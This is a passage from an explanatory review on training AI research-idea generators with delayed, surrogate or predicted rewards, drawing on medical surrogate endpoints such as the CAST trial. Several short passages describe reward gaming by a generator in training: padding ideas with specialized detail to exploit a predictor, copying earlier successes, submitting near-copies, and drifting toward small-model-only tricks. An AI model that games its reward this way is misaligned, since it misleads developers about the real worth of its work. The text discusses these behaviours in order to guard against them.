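where $m$ is the share of plausible prediction models that expect a success. An idea that splits the models evenly and has an 80% chance of missing the deadline scores $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.20$. One that 90% of the models expect to succeed scores only $0.09 \times 0.8 \approx 0.07$, so the first is the better use of the money. In simulations, this rule beat random selection at every budget.

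### Updating as evidence arrives

A developer does not have to choose between an early signal and the final result. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, combined the two for podcast recommendations at Spotify. The aim was to recommend shows that people would keep listening to for 60 days, but a new show has no 60-day data. Their method works like this:

1. Use older shows with complete records to learn how each day's listening relates to the 60-day result.
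2. For each new show, combine that knowledge with the listening so far to estimate the final result and its uncertainty.
3. Draw a random value from each show's range of likely results and recommend the show with the highest draw. This technique is called Thompson sampling.
4. Update the estimates as new listening data arrive.

In a live randomized test, recommendations that used the partial data did better than those that did not, and Spotify adopted the approach.

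For research ideas, the signals could be the results of a first experiment and then a replication. In the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 ideas are true, a positive first result raises an idea's chance of being true from 10% to 64%, and a second positive result raises it to 97%. A negative first result lowers it to 2%. The developer can use the current probability as a provisional reward and revise it after each test.

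Thompson sampling prevents early luck from deciding which ideas get pursued. Suppose one family of ideas has an estimated success rate of 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another has 25% with a standard deviation of 15 points. The second family gets the higher draw about 38% of the time, so the developer keeps learning about it.

Early signals help only if their relationship to the final result is stable. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the loss from not knowing the best option at the start. With $K$ options, $T$ rounds and a delay of $d$ rounds, this loss grows roughly as $\sqrt{(K + d)T}$ when the relationship can change arbitrarily, which is no better than with no early signal. When the relationship is stable and the signal takes one of $s$ values, the smaller of $s$ and $d$ replaces $d$ in this formula. With 10 families of ideas, a delay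 of 1,200 ideas and three possible pilot results, a stable relationship reduces the loss by a factor of about ten ($\sqrt{1210/13}$), ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Spreading a final reward over earlier steps

A research project ends with one result but consists of many steps. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, introduced a way to divide the final reward among them. They train a model to predict the final reward from the steps so far, then credit each step with the change in the prediction. An invented project that ends in success might look like this:

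| Step | Predicted chance of success afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | |
| Idea | 25% | +0.15 |
| Plan | 45% | +0.20 |
| Code | 35% | −0.10 |
| Successful result | 100% | +0.65 |

The credits add up to 0.90, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting prediction of 0.10. Every attempt at the same problem starts from the same prediction, so subtracting it does not affect comparisons between those attempts. The last credit, 0.65, is the part of the success that the model could not predict from the idea, plan and code, and it includes luck.

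Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving rewards between steps leaves the best strategy unchanged, provided each attempt's total stays the same. Poor predictions only slow learning. But the predictor must be trained on finished attempts, so the method does not shorten the wait for the first outcomes. It can also credit the wrong step. For example, if the plan restates the idea, the predictor can rely on the plan alone, and the idea gets too little credit.

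Recent methods for training language-model agents assign credit to individual steps. AgentPRM (2025), as described in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), scores each action by its promise and its progress towards the goal. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the language model to assess afterwards which steps mattered. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for single steps, in proportions that depend on the model's uncertainty at each step. This method had the highest average success rates of those compared on two standard tests, ALFWorld and WebShop.

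Those tests are simulations that an agent can attempt thousands of times, which isn't possible with a three-year study. Asking a model which steps mattered also makes the reward depend on AI judgment again, although the model has more information to judge with when it knows the result.

Simulations can also remove luck directly. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) restores a simulated business to a saved morning and runs four continuations with identical future random events, so differences between them come from the agents' decisions. In computational research, a developer can similarly test every idea with the same data order and random seed. If each result has a standard deviation of 0.01, and sharing the data order and seed gives two results a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of their difference falls from 0.014 to 0.006. The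 benefit may be smaller for ideas that change the code a lot, because the same seed can then have different effects.

### Separating the idea from its execution

A simple way to think about a result is as a sum:

$$\text{result} = \text{average} + \text{idea} + \text{plan} + \text{execution} + \text{luck}$$

One test of one idea cannot separate these parts. In Si and colleagues' evolutionary search, for example, the same model wrote both the ideas and the code, so each model's results reflect its skill at both. Testing each idea with several executors, and several ideas with each executor, solves this. Here three executors test three ideas from fixed plans, and the invented results are gains over a baseline in percentage points:

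| | Executor 1 | Executor 2 | Executor 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Idea B | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Idea C | 0 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Idea A is 2 points better than average, and Executor 2 is 2 points worse. If the developer had tested A only with Executor 2 and C only with Executor 3, C would have looked twice as good as A.

The averages predict a gain of 2 points for Idea C with Executor 3, but the result was 4. The extra 2 points could be luck, or the executor could be unusually good at that kind of idea. Running the same combination again would help show which. To measure the effect of the plan, the developer can have two planners each write a plan for every idea and give both plans to the same executors.

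Running all nine combinations twice takes 18 runs instead of 3, so this makes sense only for a sample of ideas. For the rest, the developer can use the same executor for every idea in a GRPO group. Subtracting the group's average then removes any boost the executor gives to every idea equally, but not its tendency to do better with simple ideas.

### Ideas that others would have had anyway

Even when a result clearly comes from the idea, someone else might have had the same idea a month later. One measure of the generator's contribution is the time it saved. Suppose two ideas are each worth 10 units a year once someone acts on them. If others would have found the first after one year and the second after eight, the generator contributed 10 units with the first and 80 with the second.

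Nobody can observe when others would have had an idea, but a developer can estimate how obvious it was by asking other generators the same question. If a share $q$ of their attempts contain the idea and $y$ is its outcome score, the reward could be

$$r = y(1 - q)$$

A successful idea would receive a credit of 0.1 if it appears in 90% of attempts and 0.9 if it appears in 10%. Edwards and colleagues similarly subtracted the hits that a frozen model would have found.

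Matching ideas with later papers creates the opposite incentive, since a match proves that someone else had the idea too. Rewarding matches more when they took longer to appear would reduce this problem, because an idea that researchers reached after three years was probably less obvious than one they reached after three months.

Discounting obvious ideas is useful for a developer who wants to speed up science as a whole. A laboratory that only wants good experiments should not do it, because an obvious idea that works is still worth testing. In both cases, the developer should record whether each idea worked and keep that record separate from any discounted reward. Otherwise a reward model may learn that obvious ideas tend to be wrong.

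### DiscoveryRSI's credit system

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryRSI*, divide credit among AI agents that develop biomedical hypotheses together. A Lead agent chooses directions, Generation agents propose hypotheses and Evolution agents revise them. The credit starts from AI critics' assessments of the hypotheses and not from experimental results, so this is training on judged promise. The rules for dividing the credit could also work with real results:

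1. Critics compare pairs of hypotheses blind. A rating system called TrueSkill turns their preferences into a rating and an uncertainty for each hypothesis.
2. The system ranks hypotheses by the rating minus twice the uncertainty and converts the rank into a weight between 0.5 and 2. Having few comparisons or high uncertainty lowers the weight. Making real progress on an earlier version, or a necessary repair to it, adds up to 0.25.
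3. Agents that coordinated the work share 20% of the weight, and those that produced or supported the hypothesis share 80%. With one agent of each type, the Lead gets 0.2 of the weight, and the Generation and Evolution agents get 0.4 each. If the records don't show who did part of the work, nobody gets that share.
4. A family of related hypotheses can earn at most 2 in total, and so can a single agent's run.
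5. The model trains by imitating the outputs that earned credit, in proportion to the credit.

A hypothesis with a weight of 1.5 would give the three agents 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. If the agents registered four versions, each with a weight of 1.5, the total of 6 would exceed the limit and each weight would shrink to 0.5. Agents therefore gain little from submitting near-copies.

The shares are fixed in advance, and Zhong and colleagues say the shares are not estimates of what each agent caused. If an Evolution agent turns a poor proposal into a good one, the Generation agent still gets a 0.4 share. The system also never penalizes a weak hypothesis. Any hypothesis that passes the basic checks gets a weight of at least 0.5 before the limits apply, so training makes even the lowest-ranked of these somewhat more likely.

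An AI judge's average rating of the hypotheses rose from 4.86 to 5.39 out of 10 over two rounds of training. Most of the gain came from better-specified tests, while the ratings for importance and novelty fell.

Zhong and colleagues also compared the hypotheses with papers published up to October 14, 2026. They counted a correspondence if a later paper supplied something useful for developing or testing the hypothesis, such as an experimental design or a measurement. The later paper did not have to test or confirm the hypothesis.

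| System | Hypotheses with a correspondence | Rate | Papers counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryRSI-27B | 74 of 1,176 | 6.3% | April 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 14 of 257 | 5.4% | September 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 of 36 | 2.8% | August 2026 |
| GPT-6 | 59 of 2,341 | 2.5% | Varies by version |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 of 131 | 2.3% | May 2026 |

DiscoveryRSI had about 18 months of later papers to match, compared with about five for Claude and less than two for DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek came close to the same rate. DiscoveryRSI is based on a Qwen model, and the April 2025 date is a stand-in for the whole Qwen family rather than the model's known training cutoff, so it may have seen some of the papers it seems to anticipate.

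Claude's low rate is partly an artifact of its very long proposals. The search processed only the beginning of each one, so only 15 of the 131 were judged. Among judged proposals, Claude's rate was 20.0% and DiscoveryRSI's was 20.8%.

The comparison also can't show whether the credit system helped, because the published results leave out the untrained Qwen model. There is no evidence that any researcher saw the hypotheses, so the 6.3% figure measures overlap with later work, not influence on it.

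## Choosing intermediate rewards, with lessons from surrogate endpoints in medicine

When final results are years away, a generator has to learn from something that arrives sooner, such as the results of a pilot experiment. Medicine has faced the same problem for decades, because trials that count deaths are slow and large. Researchers often use a surrogate endpoint instead, which is an early measurement that takes the place of the outcome patients care about. Some surrogates have worked well, but others led doctors to prescribe drugs that killed people, even though the surrogate did predict who would die.

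### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system, and many survivors then have extra beats in the ventricles, the main pumping chambers. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors worried about these beats because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Studies had also found that survivors with more extra beats were more likely to die, even after allowing for how well their hearts pumped.

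Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so they seemed likely to save lives, but nobody had shown that they prevented deaths. Even so, their makers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them by April 1989 (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set out to test this in 1987. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the registry record, lists 27 centers and a target of 4,400 patients. The trial worked like this:

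1. Doctors recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms.
2. Each patient openly tried encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, to see whether it suppressed the beats.
3. Patients whose beats it suppressed then received either the drug or a placebo at random, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

By March 1989, the drugs had suppressed extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, who then entered the randomized comparison. This was a favorable test of the surrogate because it excluded patients in whom the drugs had failed to do so.

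After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The *Preliminary report* (1989) puts the relative risk at 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The institute stopped both drugs in April 1989. A later analysis covered slightly more patients:

| | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
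|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs increased the arrhythmia deaths they were supposed to prevent. The exact mechanism is unknown, but Maloney notes that such drugs can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the follow-up trial of moricizine was also stopped early, after excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

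### Torcetrapib and blood pressure

People with more HDL ("good") cholesterol and less LDL ("bad") cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. In a trial of 15,067 high-risk patients, all of whom took the standard drug atorvastatin, adding the drug torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%. The American College of Cardiology's summary, *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010), reports that 1.2% of the torcetrapib group died, compared with 0.8% of those taking atorvastatin alone. Major cardiovascular events were also more common with torcetrapib, at 6.2% compared with 5.0%. The organizers had planned an average follow-up of 4.5 years but stopped the trial after a median of 550 days.

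Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone, so a side effect may have caused the harm. But results for evacetrapib, which blocks the same protein, suggest a second problem: better cholesterol readings may not prevent cardiovascular events. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues report in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* that the drug improved cholesterol readings, yet 12.9% of patients who took it had a cardiovascular event, compared with 12.8% on placebo.

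Blood pressure has been a much more reliable surrogate. Several classes of drug lower it through different mechanisms, and in large trials they also prevented strokes. That variety is important evidence for the surrogate, because if only one kind of drug had worked, the benefit might have come from something else the drug did.

### What a valid surrogate requires

The statistician Ross Prentice set a strict standard for surrogates in the year the arrhythmia drugs failed. According to Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, a test for whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether they differ on the true outcome. Let $\lambda(t)$ be the death rate at time $t$, $S$ a patient's surrogate readings up to then, and $x$ the treatment. Prentice's two criteria are:

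$$\lambda(t \mid S, x) = \lambda(t \mid S) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda(t \mid S) \neq \lambda(t)$$

The first criterion requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the risk of death, so that once you know a patient's surrogate readings, also knowing the treatment doesn't help you predict that risk. The second requires only that the surrogate help predict death. Extra heartbeats met only the second criterion.

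Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing cholesterol drugs. In the torcetrapib trial, patients whose blood pressure rose more died less often (0.9% against 1.5%), though this comparison was not planned in advance.

The first criterion is easy to apply to research. Suppose that, among ideas with the same pilot result, 60% of new methods hold up in a full study but only 30% of changes to settings do. The pilot result then doesn't capture an important difference between the two kinds of idea, and a generator trained on pilot results will produce too many changes to settings.

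### How a surrogate can improve while the outcome gets worse

In 1996 the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew the causal routes by which surrogates fail. Here they are with research equivalents:

| Causal route | What happens | Research equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Disease → surrogate, and separately disease → outcome | Changing the surrogate does nothing for the outcome | Confident writing often accompanies good results, but adding it doesn't improve an idea |
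| Disease → outcome by several routes, only one through the surrogate | The benefit is smaller than the surrogate suggests | A method fixes the one weakness that the pilot measures |
| Treatment → outcome, bypassing the surrogate | The surrogate misses a real benefit | A method helps only in large models |
| Treatment → harm, by a route unrelated to the disease | The outcome can get worse while the surrogate improves | A change speeds up early training but makes long runs unstable |

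An invented example shows why correlation isn't enough to distinguish these routes. Of 1,000 heart attack survivors, 500 have frequent extra heartbeats. Without treatment, 15% of those 500 and 5% of the others die within a year, for a total of 100 deaths. A drug suppresses the extra beats in 400 of the 500.

| If extra beats… | and the drug… | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| cause the additional deaths | has no other effect | 60 |
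| only indicate a damaged heart | has no other effect | 100 |
| only indicate a damaged heart | kills another 5% of all patients | 150 |

The last row shows the surrogate paradox, in which the surrogate predicts the outcome and the treatment improves the surrogate, yet the outcome gets worse. The drug has killed 50 people, but looking only at treated patients would not reveal this, because frequent beats still correlate with death among them. Of the 100 who still have frequent beats, 20% die, compared with about 14% of the other 900.

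*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden common causes of a surrogate and the long-term outcome can make the surrogate overstate a treatment's long-term benefit, even when the treatment affects that outcome only through the surrogate. In research, skilled teams tend to get both better pilot results and better final results, so records of past projects exaggerate how much improving a pilot result would improve the final one.

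### Comparing effects across many trials

Comparing trials is a better way to check a surrogate than correlating it with the outcome across patients. Each trial is one point on a plot of the treatment's effect on the outcome against its effect on the surrogate. If treatments that move the surrogate more also move the outcome more, the surrogate is useful for choosing between treatments.

Cancer researchers usually measure these effects as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.70 for death means that patients on the treatment die at a rate 30% lower than those in the comparison group. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* (2026) compared the two effects in 15 breast cancer trials. The surrogate, PFS2, is roughly the time until the cancer has progressed twice or the patient has died. Its effects correlated with survival effects at 0.71, and the fitted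 line had a slope of 0.534 on a logarithmic scale. If the line passes through the point of no effect, a PFS2 hazard ratio of 0.70 predicts a survival hazard ratio of

$$0.70^{0.534} \approx 0.83$$

so a 30% improvement in the surrogate becomes a 17% improvement in survival. In a check that used early PFS2 results and later survival data from nine trials, the share of variation explained fell from 51% to 31%, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

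The fitted line also gives a cut-off called the surrogate threshold effect. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* defines it as the smallest surrogate effect at which the 95% prediction interval for survival excludes harm. Smaller improvements in the surrogate don't justify confidence that patients will live longer.

According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a German health institute judges a surrogate by the 95% confidence interval of the correlation. It calls the surrogate highly reliable if the lower end is at least 0.85, and invalid if the upper end is no more than 0.70. The interval for PFS2 ran from 0.20 to 0.89, so PFS2 is neither. The same paper recommends validating a surrogate separately for each class of drug.

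### Cancer drugs approved on surrogates

US regulators often approve cancer drugs because they shrink tumors or delay the cancer's growth. Later survival results show how often this works out:

- Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad (2024), in *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, examined 392 approvals from 2006 to 2023. Researchers later tested 147 of the surrogate-based approvals for survival, and 38 (26%) showed a benefit.
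- *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found a survival benefit in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials (33%).
- Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 drug uses that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. An estimated 179,000 patients on Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, got early access to these drugs, and 45% of them received one for a use with a survival benefit.

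Some of the remaining drugs are useful. A trial may be too small to detect a modest benefit, and patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which hides its effect. But some approvals turned out badly. Regulators approved olaparib for one group of ovarian cancer patients based on tumor responses among 137 people. A later trial of 266 patients found that it had a negative effect on survival, as *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review* recounts, and the company withdrew the drug for that use.

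The study meant to confirm a surrogate result can also rely on a surrogate. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports that, of 48 drug uses that moved from accelerated to regular approval, only 40% did so based on survival. A developer makes the same mistake by checking a pilot result only against a slightly larger pilot.

Regulators have nevertheless come to rely more on early signals. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 approvals. The share based on survival fell from 40% in 2006–2010 to 18.7% in 2021–2025, while the share based on tumor response rose from 10% to 42.6%.

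Using a weak surrogate can be reasonable if it lets a few great drugs through early and later trials rule out the rest. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access added about 76,000 years of life, 68% of it from three approvals. False successes do more harm when training an idea generator, because each one also makes the generator propose more ideas like it.

### The surrogate index

Economists often have several early measurements and no single good one. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining them into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the final outcome $Y$ from early measurements $S$ and background facts $X$:

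$$\mu(S, X) = E[Y \mid S, X]$$

The researcher fits $\mu$ on older cases with known final outcomes, applies it to everyone in a new experiment, and compares the average prediction with and without the treatment. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions, where $A$ is the treatment and $G$ indicates whether a case comes from the old data or the new experiment.

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
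|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | $A \perp (Y(a), S(a)) \mid X$ | In the new experiment, nothing hidden affects both who gets the treatment and how they do. Random assignment ensures this. |
| Surrogacy | $A \perp Y \mid S, X$ | The early measurements capture the treatment's whole effect, as in Prentice's first criterion. |
| Comparability | $G \perp Y \mid S, X$ | The same early measurements predict the same final outcome in the old data and the new experiment. |

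For research ideas, the index might be 0.3 times the gain in a pilot plus 0.5 times the gain on a second dataset. An idea that gains 4 points in the pilot and 1 on the second dataset scores 1.7, while an idea that gains 2 and 3 scores higher, at 2.1, despite having half the pilot gain.

Businesses have tested the method against real long-term results. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Targeting customers to maximize revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) applied the method to 200 Netflix experiments and concluded that the benefit of running more tests in a faster cycle probably outweighs the loss of reliability.

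A cruder option is the "autosurrogate", which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes as the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. Rewarding an AI training method for its gain in a small model is an example of using an autosurrogate.

### When small models can stand in for large ones

Testing every idea on a large model would cost far too much, so almost everyone who develops language models tests ideas on small ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that researchers can rely on loss in small runs when they change the model itself, but that small runs are much less informative about changes to the training data or about performance on particular tasks. On some benchmarks, small models do no better than chance (*Signal and Noise*, 2025), so a reward based on those benchmarks would be mostly noise.

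Rankings can also reverse. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) notes that a dataset that looks better in a model with 150 million parameters can be worse in one with a billion, because the loss falls at different rates as models grow. In this invented example, the numbers are the loss above the lowest level any model could reach:

| | 50 million | 150 million | 1 billion | 10 billion |
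|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 1.116 | 1.000 | 0.827 | 0.657 |
| Idea A | 1.059 | 0.970 | 0.833 | 0.693 |
| Idea B | 1.164 | 1.020 | 0.812 | 0.616 |

A reward based on either small size would favor A, although B is much better at 10 billion. Comparing the two small sizes shows that A's advantage shrinks from 5% to 3% as size increases, while B's disadvantage shrinks from 4% to 2%. Extending those trends to 10 billion gives the right answer here, but it magnifies random error about sixfold, so the developer would have to repeat the small runs many times.

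*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It used models with under 100 million parameters to rank datasets for a model with 1.2 billion. It also applied a relationship fitted on one dataset to another to predict results at 7 billion parameters. The second test was small because each additional dataset required training two more large models.

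### A procedure for validating an early reward

A developer who wants to reward ideas for their small-model results can borrow medicine's checks.

1. **Name the final outcome.** It should be specific, such as the loss of a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a fixed amount of data per parameter. "A better model" is too vague to validate anything.

2. **Collect cases with both measurements.** The developer could take 30 changes to the training program, including ones that failed in small models, and test each at several sizes. If the amount of data grows with the model, a 1-billion run costs about 44 times as much as a 150-million run, and a 10-billion run about 4,400 times as much. Most of the changes will therefore have to stop at 1 billion, with a handful going on to 10 billion.

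3. **Compare effects instead of raw scores.** For each change, subtract the starting code's result at the same size, then check whether larger gains in small models go with larger gains in big ones. *Signal and Noise* uses a related measure called decision accuracy, which is how often small models pick the better of two options. Changes to settings, architecture and data need separate checks, just as different classes of drug do.

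4. **Decide how good is good enough.** If the true correlation is 0.95, about 15 changes are enough to put the lower end of the confidence interval at 0.85. If it is 0.90, that takes about 86. GRPO may not need such a high standard, because it only compares ideas. If both effects follow a bell curve, even a correlation of 0.70 picks the better of two ideas about 75% of the time.

5. **Set a minimum gain.** The equivalent of the surrogate threshold effect is the smallest gain in a small model that reliably predicts some gain in a large one. Smaller differences should count as ties.

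6. **Revalidate after training.** Optimization changes which ideas the generator proposes, so the comparability assumption can fail even if it held at the start. Suppose 80% of the ideas that pass in small models also work in large ones, and the other 20% are tricks that help only small models. If the tricks score slightly higher, training could raise their share to 70%. The reward would keep rising while the share of passing ideas that work in large models fell to 30%.

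The last check can be small. The developer can run ten randomly chosen passing ideas from the trained generator at the larger size, much as the arrhythmia trial randomized only patients whose extra beats had gone away. If 80% of all passing ideas still worked at that size, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes in the ten would be less than 1%. If the rate had fallen to 30%, the chance would be about 85%.

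Also running ten ideas that failed in small models would show whether the reward is missing ideas that work only at scale. If either group gives a bad result, the developer should pause training to add the new cases to the old ones and refit the reward.

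## Rewarding ideas for their predicted results

When training takes tens of thousands of ideas, testing them all requires a lot of compute, even on small models. A reward model that reads each idea and predicts how the experiment would turn out needs less. Its predictions need the same validation as any other surrogate, and the generator can learn to propose ideas that the reward model overrates.

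### Predicting which of two ideas works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models can predict which of two research ideas will perform better. Each question describes a research goal, defined by a set of benchmarks, and two competing ideas with all results removed. The model has to pick the idea that wins on more of the benchmarks.

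The ideas and results came from AI conference papers. Wen and colleagues paired only ideas that the same paper had compared, since different papers often use different settings. This gave them 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, and at least one idea in every test pair appeared after the model's training data ended.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, even when it could search earlier papers. Fine-tuning on the 6,000 outcomes raised this to 77%. Fine-tuning on the model's own written reasoning did not help (48%), so a developer copying the method should train on the outcomes alone.

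Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers and gave them 45 of the pairs on language-model topics. The majority vote of five researchers was right 48.9% of the time, and the system was right 64.4% of the time, a difference of seven pairs. A harder test used 33 comparisons between ideas that had not been public, taken from the Stanford study in which researchers carried out human and AI ideas. The system got 21 right (63.6%), but with so few comparisons its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 78%, so it may have done no better than chance.

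The system resisted some obvious tricks, such as adding a famous lab's name to the losing idea. But its accuracy was 80.6% when the winning idea was the more specialized one, with mechanisms tailored to its problem, and 62.0% when the losing idea was more specialized. This gap does little harm when ranking ideas people have already written, but a generator in training could exploit it by adding specialized detail to every idea.

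Wen and colleagues suggested using their system as a reward model but did not train a generator with it. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) have since built a larger set of 11,488 pairs in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*.

### Research world models

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied predictors that estimate the size of an improvement rather than just picking the better idea. They call such a predictor a research world model. It takes a description of a starting system and a proposed change, and predicts how much the change would improve the system's score.

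The predictor was given records of past experiments in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned. Each record gives the starting system, the change and the measured gain. The collection has 2,653 records from nine research environments, which cover training language models from scratch, training them further and making them run faster. The experiments took 171,862 GPU-hours.

Records from the same environment raised the average rank correlation between predicted and real gains from 0.506 to 0.774. Records from other environments raised it from 0.628 to 0.729 on a different set of tests. More reasoning helped less than adding records. In one environment, moving Claude Opus 5 from its lowest to highest reasoning setting raised the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.892.

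To see whether better predictions lead to better research, Wang and colleagues simulated eight rounds of experiments on a small model. Sixteen new changes became available each round, and the predictor chose three to test. After all 24 tests, the best gain was 15.8% larger if the predictor had started with 244 records from the same environment, and 11.6% larger if it had started with 244 from other environments. The 24 tests don't include the experiments needed to produce those starting records, which are about ten times as many. The approach is worthwhile when the records already exist or will serve many projects.

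Records can also mislead. One starting system, NanoChat, already used an optimizer called Muon. A simple statistical method that looked up similar changes elsewhere predicted that a Muon variant would help by 0.018, because such changes had mostly helped systems that didn't use Muon. The variant actually hurt by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without any records, predicted that it would hurt by 0.035.

Each prediction cost about $0.40, compared with roughly $127 for a typical experiment. There is less evidence from outside AI research. *SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, contains 405 prediction tasks from physics, biology and chemistry. Wang and colleagues note that its results showed limits in both accuracy and confidence.

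### Choosing experiments with predictions

The safest use of a predictor is to decide which ideas to run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a research agent write 15 candidate programs at a time, and a language model chose which one to run by comparing them in a knockout tournament. They used comparisons because language models were unreliable at forecasting absolute results. The agent's average score on 20 machine-learning tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the predictor could run small pilot experiments first. Running every candidate and keeping the best would have scored 0.748.

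A bad prediction wastes one experiment if researchers use predictions only to choose which ideas to test. But when the prediction is the reward, most ideas are never tested, and a bad prediction changes what the generator proposes next.

### Training a proposer on predicted gains

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to the way small language models are built and trained. They estimate that running 25,600 proposals at 45 GPU-hours each would cost over $16 million. Their method samples about that many proposals and runs only 200 experiments:

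1. They ran 100 experiments on the training tasks and put the results in the prompt of a predictor, GPT-6-sol.
2. The proposer read a task and up to eight earlier results for it, then wrote eight proposals.
3. The predictor estimated each proposal's gain, and a variant of GRPO reinforced the better ones.
4. At three points during training, they ran about 30 to 40 of the current proposals that the predictor rated highest, and added the results to its prompt.

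The predicted gain $\hat g$ needs scaling, because a gain that is large for one task may be within the noise for another. The basic reward is

$$r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\hat g}{\tau},\ -6,\ 6\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the larger of two quantities: the variation between identical runs of the starting system, and the typical spread of predicted gains on that task. Clipping stops one extreme prediction from dominating an update. A small bonus goes to proposals that use a less common approach than the rest of their group.

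A proposal that repeats the starting system or an earlier experiment gets 1 point less than the worst valid proposal in its group. Without this rule, the proposer could look through the earlier results, copy the best one and collect a high predicted gain, although running it again would teach nobody anything. A proposal that the executor cannot implement gets −6. An invented group of four, leaving out the bonus, shows how this works:

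| Proposal | Scaled prediction | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and promising | 2.0 | 2.0 | +3.5 |
| New but harmful | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Copy of an earlier success | 3.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Impossible to implement | None | −6.0 | −4.5 |

Each advantage here is the proposal's reward minus the group's average, as in Dr. GRPO. The harmful proposal gets a positive advantage only because the impossible one lowers the average. Without the impossible proposal, the harmful one's advantage would be −0.5. A smaller penalty for invalid proposals would reduce this problem.

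### What happened when they ran the proposals

Lin and colleagues tested the trained proposer with real experiments on ten tasks it had not trained on, at 78 points in the research process. Most of the tasks involved ordinary language models, and the rest diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The gains are improvements in how well the changed model predicts text, in thousandths of a bit per byte for ordinary models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models.

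| Proposer | Ordinary models, average gain | Ordinary models, harmful proposals | Diffusion models, average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, given 300 records | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 |
| GPT-6-sol, given 300 records | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on predicted gains | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 |

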